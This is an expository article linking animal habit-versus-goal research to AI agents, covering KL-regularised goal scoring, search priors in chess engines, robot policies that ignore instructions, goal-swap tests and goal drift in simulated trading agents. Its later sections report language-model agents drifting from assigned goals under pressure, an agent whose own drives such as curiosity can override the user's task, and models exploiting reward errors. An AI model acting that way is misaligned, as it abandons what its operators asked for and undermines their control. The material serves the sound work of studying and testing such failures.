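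These are trainers' reports without control groups, and the Brelands selected them from their failures. But the same problem developed in one pig after another, so it was probably not an accident of training. The rooting also differs from displacement activity, because it is part of feeding behaviour and the pig was working for food.

### A bias that reverses the choice

Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, model these failures as a bias added to learned action values. Take the pigeon that loses its food if it pecks. Let *Q*(wait) and *Q*(peck) be the learned values of the two actions, and let *v* be the average reward the bird has come to expect when the key lights up. The weight of the Pavlovian response, *ω*, lies between 0 and 1. The scores are

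wait = (1 − *ω*)(*Q*(wait) − *v*)

peck = (1 − *ω*)(*Q*(peck) − *v*) + *ωv*

The last term is the bias. It grows with the expected food, but it always favours pecking, even if pecking prevents the food from arriving.

Suppose the pigeon has learned that waiting is worth 1 and pecking 0, and has received food on half of its recent trials, so *v* = 0.5. The scores are then:

| Pavlovian weight *ω* | Wait | Peck | Higher score |
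|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | Wait |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Peck |

Both rows have the same, correct learned values, so further training on what pecking does would not help the second pigeon. With *v* at 0.5, pecking scores higher whenever *ω* is above two-thirds.

The model turns scores into probabilities, so the pigeon sometimes takes the action with the lower score. The more it pecks, the less food it gets, which lowers *v* and weakens the bias. In the simulations by Dayan and colleagues, a pigeon with a weight of 0.8 eventually waited on only about 40 per cent of trials, while one with a weight of 0.2 nearly always waited.

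The equations also suggest why hunger made the Brelands' animals perform worse. Suppose hunger doubles the value of food, and keep the settings Dayan and colleagues used for choice. At a weight of 0.2, the pigeon waits on nearly 100 per cent of trials instead of 95. At a weight of 0.8, it waits on about 34 per cent instead of 38. Greater hunger strengthens both the learned preference and the bias, so it helps only if the learned preference is already strong enough.

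Dayan and colleagues also simulated an agent walking to food in a maze while a light that had signalled food shone elsewhere. As the Pavlovian weight increased, the light drew the agent off course from more starting points. They compare this with Wolfgang Köhler's experiment, in which dogs had to go around a curved fence to reach food. Dogs released far from the food ran around the fence, but those released close to it ran straight at the food and got stuck.

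The bias can also help. If the light were near the food, approaching it would bring the agent closer to its goal. Guidi and colleagues used this idea in simulated agents that navigated using radio signals. When the signals could bias their choices, agents adapted faster than those that learned only from the results of their actions.

### Override or economy

The overtrained rat is probably the best animal example of a habit overriding a goal. Switching off its infralimbic cortex makes its behaviour sensitive to the food's value again, which suggests that its goal-directed system could have made the right choice all along.

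The habit may still be sensible on average. Daw and colleagues argue that the habit and planning systems pursue "identical rational ends" and differ only in how they estimate value. Suppose planning takes effort worth 0.01 pellets per press, or ten pellets over 1,000 presses. If the food loses its value once in that time and the habit causes 50 useless presses, each wasting effort worth 0.05 pellets, the rat loses only 2.5 pellets. It acts against its goal on those 50 presses but is better off overall. This would no longer hold if one of those presses could kill it.

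The pigeon's pecking is harder to defend as efficient, because the bird keeps losing food in a task where it has some evidence that waiting brings food. Approaching signs of food presumably worked well where its ancestors lived. Dayan and colleagues think evolution may therefore have given such responses a high weight, and that another control process could lower that weight when the responses do harm.

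It is less clear whether the pigs carried coins out of habit or for the food's current value. They had carried them properly for weeks, but nobody tested which it was. Dayan and colleagues suspect that Pavlovian responses interfere more with habits than with planned actions, because a planner can take into account that dropping the coin delays the meal. If so, practice may have turned the pigs' coin-carrying into a habit before rooting took over. Lesions like those used in rats could test this, since blocking the habit system should then reduce the drift.

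## Hybrid AI agents and when the learned policy wins

In the model of the pigeon, correct learned values were not enough, because a bias towards pecking entered the choice after them. An AI agent with a goal module can fail in a similar way. Its learned policy favours whatever was common in training, and how easily the goal module can outweigh that depends on how the designer has connected the two. There are four main ways to connect them, and many agents combine several:

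1. The goal is an input to the policy. The delivery robot's network receives the address along with the camera image and produces a movement.
2. The goal scores the policy's proposals. The network proposes rolling out or staying in the lift, the goal module scores each, and a formula combines the scores with the network's preferences.
3. The goal directs a planner. The planner turns the address into subgoals such as "stay in the lift", and the policy carries them out.
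4. The goal is a check. The policy chooses, and the goal module can only refuse.

### Where each design settles the conflict

Physical Intelligence's robot model π0.7 is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction stating the goal, and produces movements. The network itself is the arbiter, resolving any conflict between the instruction and its learned habits as it computes a movement. The instruction doesn't rank the possible movements, so an observer who suspects that a habit has overridden it has to judge which movement the instruction required.

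In the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, one part of the network proposes moves, another estimates who will win, and a search procedure combines their scores to choose a move. Anyone can read and change the search procedure's settings.

Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini Robotics ER 2 in July. According to Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, it plans tasks with several steps and hands motor execution to a separate vision-language-action model. Such an agent has two arbiters, a planner that chooses between subgoals and a vision-language-action model that settles conflicts between the current subgoal and the model's own habits.

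A chatbot filter checks replies after the language model writes them. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. If the model writes an unacceptable reply, the program discards it and generates another. The filter can block any reply, but it can only choose among replies that the model writes.

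### How large an advantage the goal needs

When the goal module scores proposals, we can calculate when the policy wins. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the policy alone would take action *a*, called the prior, and let *r*(*a*) be the goal module's reward for it. A common approach is to choose new probabilities *π*(*a*) that make this as large as possible:

Σ *π*(*a*) *r*(*a*) − *β* Σ *π*(*a*) ln(*π*(*a*)/*p*(*a*))

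The first sum is the expected reward. The second, called the KL divergence, measures how far the agent departs from its policy's usual behaviour, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for departing. Engineers use this objective to train language models on human preferences. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same objective applies when the reward is for correct answers.

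Korbak and colleagues show that the best probabilities are

*π*\*(*a*) = *p*(*a*) exp(*r*(*a*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *Z* makes them add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for *r*(*a*) and put the result into the objective, which becomes

*β* ln *Z* − *β* Σ *π*(*a*) ln(*π*(*a*)/*π*\*(*a*))

The first term does not depend on *π*. The sum is another KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when *π* and *π*\* are the same.

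Now compare the action that the goal module favours, *g*, with the habitual action, *h*. *Z* cancels out:

*π*\*(*g*)/*π*\*(*h*) = (*p*(*g*)/*p*(*h*)) × exp((*r*(*g*) − *r*(*h*))/*β*)

The goal's choice is likelier than the habit if this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms gives the condition

*r*(*g*) − *r*(*h*) > *β* ln(*p*(*h*)/*p*(*g*))

If the policy is 1,000 times as likely to take the habitual action as the one that best serves the goal, the second action needs a reward advantage of more than 6.9*β*, since ln 1,000 is 6.9. At odds of a million to one, it needs 13.8*β*, only twice as much.

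Suppose the delivery robot is at the second floor with a parcel for the third, and its policy is 1,000 times as likely to roll out as to stay. The goal module gives staying a reward of 1 and rolling out 0, so staying has an advantage of 1. If *β* is 0.1, an advantage of 0.69 would make the two actions equally likely, so the robot stays 96 per cent of the time. If *β* is 0.2, it would take an advantage of 1.38, so the robot rolls out 87 per cent of the time even though its goal module has the correct address. For the robot to stay 99 per cent of the time, staying would have to be 99 times as likely as rolling out, which requires an advantage of 11.5*β*.

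Weak habits can add up over a long task. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the formula to whole sequences of steps by language-model agents, which it treats as black boxes. If a policy is only twice as likely to take the habitual action as the one the goal favours at each of ten steps, the habitual sequence is 1,024 times as likely as the goal's sequence. The goal's sequence then needs a total advantage of about 6.9*β* to become equally likely. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the rule one step at a time by replacing the immediate reward with the action's long-run value.

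A designer could make *β* very small so that the goal module nearly always wins, but Korbak and colleagues point out that a language model trained on reward alone ends up producing a few high-scoring outputs over and over. The reward is also only an approximation of what people want, and a model can learn to exploit its errors. Because a strong prior can protect the agent from an inaccurate score, a designer who uses the condition to predict when the policy will win must still judge separately whether it should.

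The formula describes an override only if the goal module still scores proposals while the agent acts. If engineers apply the reward only during training, the finished agent has no separate goal module, for the same reason that agents whose arbiters learned from an overall reward have none.

### The move that search never tries

A goal module can only score an action that the agent considers. Game-playing programs cannot examine every line of play, so they use the policy's prior to decide where to look. In AlphaGo Zero and Leela, each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score:

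*Q* + *cP*√*N*/(1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average result of the simulations that tried the move, and *P* is the move's prior. *N* is the number of simulations run from this position so far, *n* is the number of those that tried this move, and *c* sets the weight of the prior. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the result to update the average for each move that led there. In a match, once the simulations end, the program plays the move it tried most often.

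Suppose *c* is 1.5 and values run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The policy's favourite move has a prior of 0.9 and a value of 0.1. Another move has a prior of 0.001 and a starting value of 0, because the program has not examined it. If nearly all simulations so far have tried the favourite, *n* for the favourite is about equal to *N*. The other move gets its first look when

0.0015√*N* > 0.1 + 1.35/√*N*

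This requires √*N* to be about 78.2, so the program first tries the other move after about 6,100 simulations. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). With that many simulations, the program in the example would never examine the other move, even if that move won the game immediately.

The wait depends heavily on the prior and the starting value:

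| Prior of the neglected move | Starting value | Simulations before the first look |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 180 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 6,100 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 462,000 |
| 0.001 | −1 | 540,000 |

The last row uses the starting value from *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), which treats unexamined moves as losses. At the start of each search during training, Leela instead treats every unexamined move as a certain win, so in practice it examines each one at least once.

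Even after the program first tries the neglected move, and even if that move wins, it needs about 6,100 more simulations for the move to overtake the favourite in visits, so it would play the move only after about 12,200 in total. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) identifies both delays and proposes choosing moves directly from the estimated values and the prior instead of counting visits. It also points out that the program trains its policy on the visit counts, so training does not improve the policy's estimate for a move that the search never tries.

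The prior matters much less once the search has good estimates for both moves. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) shows that the scores of the different moves approach one another during the search. Suppose the two moves in the example have each received half of 1,600 simulations. Their scores are equal if the neglected move is better by

1.5 × (0.9 − 0.001) × 40/801 ≈ 0.07

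With 10,000 simulations, an advantage of 0.03 is enough. More search therefore weakens the policy's influence, whereas in the reward formula *β* stays the same however long the agent thinks. But the neglected move's advantage matters only if the program examines that move. A goal module cannot rank a move highest if it has never scored it, so when the agent follows its habit in this case, the policy is not, strictly speaking, overriding the goal module.

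Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, measured how well search corrects Leela's policy. They collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which an intermediate layer of the network ranked the winning move first but the final output ranked another move above it. When the engine could examine only one position, it played the policy's choice and got every puzzle wrong. It solved 54 per cent of the puzzles when it could examine 8 positions, 92 per cent with 128 and 99 per cent with 2,048.

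Search worked so quickly partly because these priors were not extreme. The policy still gave the winning move a median probability of 16 per cent. In the formula above, if the favourite has a prior of 0.5 and a value of 0.1, search first tries a move with a prior of 0.16 after four simulations.

With its training settings, Leela's search favoured the wrong move in only 49 of the puzzles. In most of those, the network wrongly scored the position after the winning move as lost, so the policy did not override a correct goal module.

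Sandmann and colleagues also found a conflict within the policy network. It had computed later moves of the winning line, but its last layers shifted towards safer play. When they changed the activity in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. The last layer is still useful overall, since removing it cut the network's rating from 2,268 to 1,670. Like an animal's habits, the preference for safety seems to help in ordinary games and do harm in unusual positions.

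### When the situation gives the task away

If the goal is only an input to the policy, there is no separate reward to compare with the prior. We can instead measure how much the goal changes what the policy does. The influence of goal *g* on action *a* in situation *s* is

*p*(*a* | *s*, *g*) − *p*(*a* | *s*)

The first term is the probability of the action given the situation and the goal. The second is its probability given the situation alone, averaged over the goals that usually occur in that situation.

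Suppose that in training, when the lift doors opened at the second floor, the parcel was for that floor 99 times out of 100 and for the third floor once. A policy that always follows the address rolls out 99 per cent of the time, but never with a third-floor parcel. The influence of a third-floor address on rolling out is therefore 0 − 0.99 = −0.99. A policy that ignores the address also rolls out 99 per cent of the time, but it does so whatever the address, so the address's influence is 0.

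With a second-floor parcel, even the obedient policy shows an influence of only 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. It is therefore hard to tell the two policies apart by watching ordinary deliveries, and a training procedure that rewards the policy for imitating those deliveries will also do little to distinguish them.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a limit on information:

*I*(*g*; *a* | *s*) ≤ *H*(*g* | *s*)

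The left side is how much the action reveals about the goal once the situation is known, and the right side is how uncertain the goal is given the situation. If second- and third-floor parcels are equally common, this uncertainty is 1 bit. At 99 to 1 it is 0.08 bits, so learning to use the address can improve the policy's predictions by at most 0.08 bits per decision on average. If every parcel is for the second floor, the uncertainty is zero, and a policy that ignores the address fits the training data perfectly.

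Lian and colleagues conclude that a model then cannot learn to use the instruction for anything the scene doesn't already reveal. This is somewhat too strong, because the limit applies only to the combinations of situations and goals in the training data. A robot that had followed addresses in other buildings might also follow a new address here, though it could not have learned to do so from this building's data.

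Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, describe the conflict with a formula that resembles the reward rule:

*p*(*a* | *s*, *g*) ∝ *p*(*a* | *s*) × *p*(*g* | *a*, *s*)

The last term measures how well the action fits the goal. If the situation alone makes rolling out 1,000 times as likely as staying, the address has to fit staying more than 1,000 times as well as it fits rolling out before staying becomes more likely. The network learns both terms together, so the designer has no *β* to adjust.

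Fang and colleagues add such a control from outside. They compute one movement with the instruction and one without it, and then exaggerate the difference:

movement = without + *ω* × (with − without)

Suppose the robot's hand would move 10 centimetres to the right without an instruction and 6 centimetres with one. With *ω* = 2 it moves 2 centimetres to the right, and with *ω* = 3 it moves 2 centimetres to the left. A large *ω* can overshoot the target, and if the instruction doesn't change the movement, no value of *ω* will help. Lian and colleagues instead change the training, rewarding the network when its planned action carries information about the instruction that the scene does not.

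### What a planner controls

A planner can make a goal more specific, but the policy below it still produces the movements. *DSWAM* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with an optional planner for household tasks. Every two seconds, the planner receives five recent camera frames and the overall task, and writes the next subtask. The policy, called the executor, uses that text as its instruction until the next update. A subtask influences the executor without replacing it, like the plans that Gat described as advice.

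Suppose the planner chooses the right subtask 95 per cent of the time, but the executor follows unfamiliar subtasks only 40 per cent of the time. The robot then does the right thing in 38 per cent of unfamiliar cases, and a perfect planner would raise this only to 40 per cent. If the subtasks are written out, an engineer can see whether the planner or the executor failed.

Dividing a task into subtasks doesn't necessarily increase the goal's influence. In towel-folding demonstrations, the towel's shape often shows which fold comes next, so the executor can learn to ignore the subtask for the same reason the delivery robot learned to ignore the address.

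Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, try to prevent this by replacing the text with a prediction of what the robot will see a short time later. They first train the policy with the true future view, so that it learns which movements lead there. That view usually gives much more information about the right movement than a short phrase does, so training favours using it. Chen and colleagues call this a strict bottleneck, but the policy also receives the current view directly. If the current view were enough to predict the movement, the policy could still learn to rely on it alone.

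Planners can also score possible plans. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, built a planner that searches through sequences of subgoals and estimates how likely each is to succeed, based on training with both failed and successful attempts. It uses these scores to choose a plan and can reject a risky one before the robot moves. But it passes the chosen subgoals to a learned policy as inputs, so how closely the robot's movements follow the plan depends on the policy's training.

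An agent's own drives can override the user's goal even before planning begins. In *Sophia* (Sun, Hong and Zhang, 2025), a layer above a language-model agent sets its goals and rewards. The agent has drives of its own, such as curiosity, and learns how to weigh them against the user's task. If curiosity outweighs the task, the lower layers may carry out the chosen goal perfectly and still not do what the user asked.

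### A check that can only refuse

For a check, Korbak and colleagues replace the reward term with a number *b*(*a*), which is 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest:

*π*\*(*a*) = *p*(*a*) *b*(*a*) / *Z*

If a check blocks an action, the probability that the agent takes it is zero, however strong the habit behind it. No finite penalty in the reward formula can guarantee this. But the check only blocks actions that it classifies as unacceptable.

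The check doesn't change the policy's preferences among acceptable actions. Suppose the goal module ranks staying in the lift highest but also accepts calling the dispatcher, and the policy is 1,000 times as likely to call as to stay. The check stops the robot from rolling out, and the robot nearly always calls the dispatcher. The policy has still overridden the goal module's first choice, though the result may be acceptable.

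A stricter check could accept only the goal module's first choice, but then the robot has to wait for the policy to propose it. If each proposal has a 0.1 per cent chance of being the right one, this takes 1,000 proposals on average, and there is a 90 per cent chance that none of the first 100 will be right. The designer therefore has to decide what the robot does while the check rejects every proposal, because standing still may be safe in a lift but dangerous on a railway track.

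### The goal-swap test

In a goal-swap test, the tester changes only the stated goal and sees whether the action changes. For the delivery robot, the tester would open the lift doors at the second floor with the same parcel, battery level and surroundings, once with a second-floor address and once with a third-floor address. If the robot rolls out both times, the address may have no influence on that choice.

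The tester should repeat both conditions, because many policies act partly at random. If the robot ignores the new address in all 20 trials, it could still follow that address up to about 14 per cent of the time. At any higher rate, 20 failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

The new goal also has to be achievable from the same starting point. *Imagining Recovery* (2026), which changes a robot's instruction halfway through a task, points out that many benchmarks give each task its own scene. Switching tasks then either changes the scene too or leaves the robot with an instruction that doesn't apply. The researchers instead put all the objects for five skills on one table, so the robot might have to pull a block it has just been pushing.

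The wording of the new goal matters too. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tests robot models with blank, negated and swapped instructions, and acknowledges that these are very basic. A blank instruction calls for no particular action, so a robot that carries on as usual hasn't disobeyed it. "Don't pick up the cup" rules out one action without saying what to do instead. An instruction that names a different object and a place to put it gives a clearer result.

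The test is harder to interpret if the agent records the wrong goal. Suppose the dispatcher says "third floor" and the speech recogniser writes "second floor". The robot rolls out, as it did before the swap, but this isn't an override, just as it wasn't when the dispatcher mistyped the address. The tester can avoid this problem by typing the new address into the goal module directly, or by reading the module after the swap. These checks help less when the goal is an input to a network, because even if the text is correct, it can be hard to tell whether the network represented the address wrongly or represented it correctly and still produced the habitual action.

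A missing skill can also look like an override. The robot may leave the lift because it has never learned to wait inside with the doors open. The tester can check this by asking it to wait at a floor where it has no habit of getting out. If it waits there but not at the second floor, it has the skill, and the habit is the more likely cause. Fang and colleagues distinguish the two problems by recording both whether a robot touches the object named in the instruction and whether it completes the task. A robot that reaches for the right cup and drops it has responded to the goal but lacks the skill.

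The boundary between a missing skill and a strong habit isn't always sharp. If a policy proposes an action once in a billion attempts, the reward formula gives that action a substantial chance when its advantage exceeds 20.7*β*, but an agent that considers only a few hundred proposals will almost certainly never find it.

The hardest case is a goal that all the components share. Suppose the goal module and the learned policy both make the robot brake for people. If the tester changes the address while someone is standing in front of the robot, it brakes with either address. That doesn't show that the robot ignores addresses, because it should brake whichever address it is given.

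Components can share a bad goal in the same way. If the goal module and the policy both learned from records of hurried deliveries, both may favour driving close to people to save time. The robot could then respond correctly to every change of address and still be dangerous. The test would reveal no conflict because no component favours slowing down. The tester would have to compare the robot's driving with an external standard, such as a minimum distance from pedestrians.

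## Tests on robot policies and language-model agents

A robot can do well on a standard test without using its instructions. In January 2026, Lian and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model on camera images alone, with the instructions hidden. They tested it on 24 simulated tasks, such as putting a can in a drawer and closing it, with 50 trials per task. It succeeded on 44.6 per cent of trials, compared with 47.8 per cent for the same kind of model trained with instructions.

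Success rates did not reveal this because each training scene was usually paired with a single task, and the test scenes were similar to the training scenes. The benchmark records only where the can ends up, so a robot that recognises the scene scores as well as one that follows the instruction.

In a second experiment, Lian and colleagues used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm that comes in four groups:

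| Task group | Success without instructions (%) | Success with instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |

In the first three groups, each scene has one task. In the Goal group, ten tasks share the same scene, so a robot that always did the same task would succeed 10 per cent of the time. The model's score of 97.4 per cent shows that it learns to use instructions when it can't succeed in training without them.

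The third experiment is harder to interpret. Lian and colleagues trained models on recordings of real robots in varied settings. The error in predicting movements was more than 60 per cent higher without instructions (0.13) than with them (0.08), so the instructions evidently helped, although the researchers call the two errors comparable. The model without instructions almost never succeeded in simulated scenes that looked different from the recordings. It may have failed because it lacked the instruction or because the visual cues it had learned were missing.

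Their remedy, which rewards actions that carry information about the instruction, raised the success rate in those unfamiliar scenes from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent. It also raised successes from 71 to 97 out of 120 on a real robot arm that had to pick up one of four vegetables.

### Asking for something else

Training a model without instructions shows that a test doesn't require them, but not whether a model trained with instructions uses them. Fang and colleagues therefore removed the instructions when testing models that had been trained with them. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1 to 69.1 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT. It fell from 96.9 to 51.7 per cent for π0.5 and from 94.2 to 18.5 per cent for π0, both predecessors of π0.7.

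They also gave the robots new tasks that were possible in the familiar scenes. π0.5 completed the new task on 13.2 per cent of trials and the scene's old task on 60.9 per cent. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4 and 78.6 per cent.

To check whether the robots had failed because they had never learned the new tasks, Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from some scenes and repeated the new instructions. Average success across the three models doubled, from 20 to 40 per cent. The robots could evidently do many of these tasks, but the familiar object distracted them.

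In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a goal-swap test on four models in ten simulated scenes, each with six objects within the robot's reach. They asked for an object other than the usual one. Depending on the model, the robot went for the usual object on 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials and for the requested one on 0.5 to 13.0 per cent. Two of the models had also learned to predict future camera images, but they hardly ever completed the new task. With real robots in six scenes, π0.5 still went for the usual object on 80.8 per cent of trials, and the model GR00T N1.7 did so on 94.2 per cent.

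The new instruction had still reached the network. Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity, which accurately identified the requested object. The wording also affected behaviour, since π0.5's success on the LIBERO Object tasks fell from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent when a random sentence replaced the instruction.

These classifiers are weaker evidence than they might seem, because the object's name is part of the input and, unsurprisingly, is still present in the network's activity. The network may represent the word "butter" without representing where the butter is.

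### Making the visual cue less reliable

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) studied how such shortcuts arise and how training can prevent them. They trained models on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and tested each task from the other's angle. In 99 per cent of these trials, π0 attempted the task it had been trained on from that angle, and it never completed the task in the instruction.

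Other models learned different habits from the same recordings. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never took the shortcut, but it completed the instructed task in only 10 per cent of the crossed trials. When the researchers replaced its vision-language component with the one π0 uses, it became prone to the shortcut too.

The researchers blocked one kind of input at a time from the part of the network that produces movements, to find where the shortcut entered. In the early layers, the images pushed the planned movement towards the wrong task. In SmolVLA's later layers, the instruction pushed it back towards the right one, but in models prone to the shortcut this correction was weak or in the wrong direction.

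Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier during training that learns to identify the task from the image features. At the same time, training adjusts those features to make the classifier fail. The features keep changing, so the instruction becomes the more reliable guide to the task. The researchers report these averages over three training runs:

| Model | Took the shortcut, before and after (%) | Succeeded on crossed trials, before and after (%) | Succeeded on familiar trials, before and after (%) |
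|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0, 0 | 10, 73 | 62, 74 |
| π0 | 99, 0 | 0, 48 | 70, 69 |
| π0.5 | 100, 28 | 0, 28 | 66, 45 |

The average for π0.5 does not show that one of its three training runs failed. The policy from that run still took the shortcut about 90 per cent of the time, while the policies from the other two stopped taking it.

New classifiers could still identify the task from the image features after training, so scrubbing had not erased the visual cue. Gerigk and colleagues also penalised π0's attention to the images directly, but it still took the shortcut on 68 per cent of crossed trials.

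They also tested a real two-armed robot that had to put a cup on the left or the right. In training, the cup's colour and a blue towel in the background indicated the correct side. On 40 crossed trials, where these cues indicated the wrong side, a version of SmolVLA with an older vision-language component followed the cues every time before scrubbing and chose the correct side every time afterwards. The researchers trained each version only once, though, so another training run might not do as well.

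These experiments involved only two tasks at a time. The researchers also used crossed trials to decide how strongly to scrub. An engineer who doesn't know which cue will mislead the robot has no such trials to tune on, so the method may work less well in practice.

### Seeing the object and reaching for its old place

In November, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* that a robot can respond to a new instruction and still not follow it. They tested six models in scenes where three locations differed: where the scene's usual target stood, where the requested object had stood in training, and where that object stood during the test.

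OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and a third model mostly moved the arm to the scene's usual target, whatever the instruction. π0, π0.5 and a variant of π0 mostly moved it to where the requested object used to be. π0 did so on 197 of 200 trials and π0.5 on 157. The instruction changed where the second group moved the arm, so a tester who checked only for a change would wrongly conclude that these models had followed it.

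This seems to conflict with the result of Jiang and colleagues, in which π0.5 nearly always went for the usual target. The results may differ partly because LIBERO puts the target of each of these tasks in one of two places, so an arm that heads for the requested object's old place will often arrive at the usual target. The two groups may also have trained π0.5 differently.

Zhang and colleagues next swapped the positions of the requested object and another object and kept the instruction the same. π0.5 closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 121 of 200 trials and on the object itself in 42. The other five models closed it at the old position in 796 of 800 trials and never on the requested object.

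A robot might return to the old place because it hasn't located the moved object, or because it has but something else overrides that information. The researchers first measured attention, which is how strongly one part of a network draws on another. In π0.5, attention from the object's name to the part of the image showing the moved object was 6.4 times the average across the image. In π0, it was 0.8 times the average.

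Attention doesn't prove that the object's location affects the movement, so they also blocked connections inside the network. The instruction can reach the part that produces movements by two routes. On the image route, the image features take up the object's name, and the movement part then reads those features. On the direct route, the movement part reads the words themselves. Masking blocks one route while leaving the image and the instruction as they were. With π0.5 and moved objects, 200 trials under each condition gave these counts:

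| Route masked | Reached the moved object | Went to the old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The first column leaves out reaches in two tasks where the object had moved to another task's usual spot, because the arm could have gone there out of habit. Its counts can therefore be smaller than the number of completed tasks.

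Masking the direct route more than doubled π0.5's reaches, which could hardly have happened if the model hadn't located the object. Masking the image route also made a difference, so the model sometimes used that location to guide its movement, but the direct route often pulled the arm back. In π0, masking the direct route didn't produce a single reach, which suggests that the model had never linked the name to the moved object. The two models therefore need different repairs, although they fail in nearly the same way.

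In π0.5, the override came from a learned response to the words themselves. In one test, the researchers removed the instruction from the image route and let the movement part read the name of a different object. The arm went to that object's old position on all 50 trials, compared with 30 when the movement part read nothing. This is an override only in a loose sense, because the network has no separate goal module.

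Ordinary tests don't reveal this habit. When the object was in its usual place, π0.5 reached it on 199 of 200 trials even with the direct route masked. Both routes led to the same spot, so success in training did little to favour either one.

The researchers then corrected the movement while the robot was running. They measured each route's effect by masking it and comparing the predicted movements, and combined them:

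new movement = usual movement + 5 × image effect − direct effect

Over 500 trials with moved objects, this raised reaches from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent of trials and completed tasks from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent. Fang and colleagues' method exaggerates the effect of the whole instruction, so it strengthens both routes. In trials with a can of soup, it cut reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50.

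The correction can only strengthen knowledge that the model already has. For example, the name "BBQ sauce" didn't draw attention to the right bottle, and the correction produced no extra reaches for it. The researchers ran all these tests in simulation with one arm, and masked routes in only two of the six models. The routes also overlap, because the words are already mixed with information from the image when the movement part reads them.

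### A trading agent under pressure

A language-model agent usually gets its goal from a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts at the start of its input. Researchers call it goal drift when the agent's actions move away from that goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured this by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each run a simulated investment fund.

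The agent's assigned goal was either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served only one of these goals. The agent was put under pressure by news reports and stakeholder emails that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to change. The drift score is how much this pressure lowered the share of its money that the agent put into stocks serving its assigned goal. If the share falls from 90 per cent without pressure to 60 per cent with it, the score is 0.3.

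All four models drifted over 30 simulated quarters when given a weak goal statement, which only named the goal. Their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A strong statement, which told the agent that this was its only goal and to ignore the other, lowered the scores significantly in every case.

An agent that gives in to a complaint under the weak statement has not clearly failed, since a human fund manager might also take an investor's email as a reason to adjust. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), researchers still have no agreed way to distinguish drift from acceptable adaptation. The strong statement makes the results easier to interpret because it specifies what the agent should do about the competing goal.

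But a strong statement was not enough to prevent drift after a long preparatory phase. In this version, the agent first pursued profit for up to 64 quarters as a step towards its real goal of low emissions, and was supposed to switch once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of preparation, and all the models drifted more as the phase grew longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, putting its new money into the right stocks in all 240 runs and failing to sell some of the old ones only in the hardest conditions. The other models also drifted more by keeping old stocks than by buying wrong ones.

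Arike and colleagues tested three explanations. One was that the prompt loses influence as more text separates it from the current decision. To test this, they replaced the preparatory phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single word or fragment. The models mostly drifted much less than after a real preparatory phase, so distance alone doesn't explain the result.

The agents might instead copy the pattern of their own earlier replies. When the researchers replaced those replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of replies. They regard this as only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant. An agent that copies gibberish also can't place trades, so it is hard to distinguish copying from a general breakdown in this test.

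Some models might also be better at reminding themselves of the real goal during the preparatory phase. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each continue from the other's preparatory phase. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Claude's preparatory phase than after its own. Claude's new investments showed some drift after GPT-4o mini's preparatory phase but none after its own. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and GPT-4o mini still drifted much more than Claude when both continued from the same record.

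### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, March 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models and an even more explicit prompt. The drift score is 0 when all the money is in the right stocks and 1 when it is all in the wrong ones. Over 30 quarters of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted, while the newer models stayed at or very near 0.

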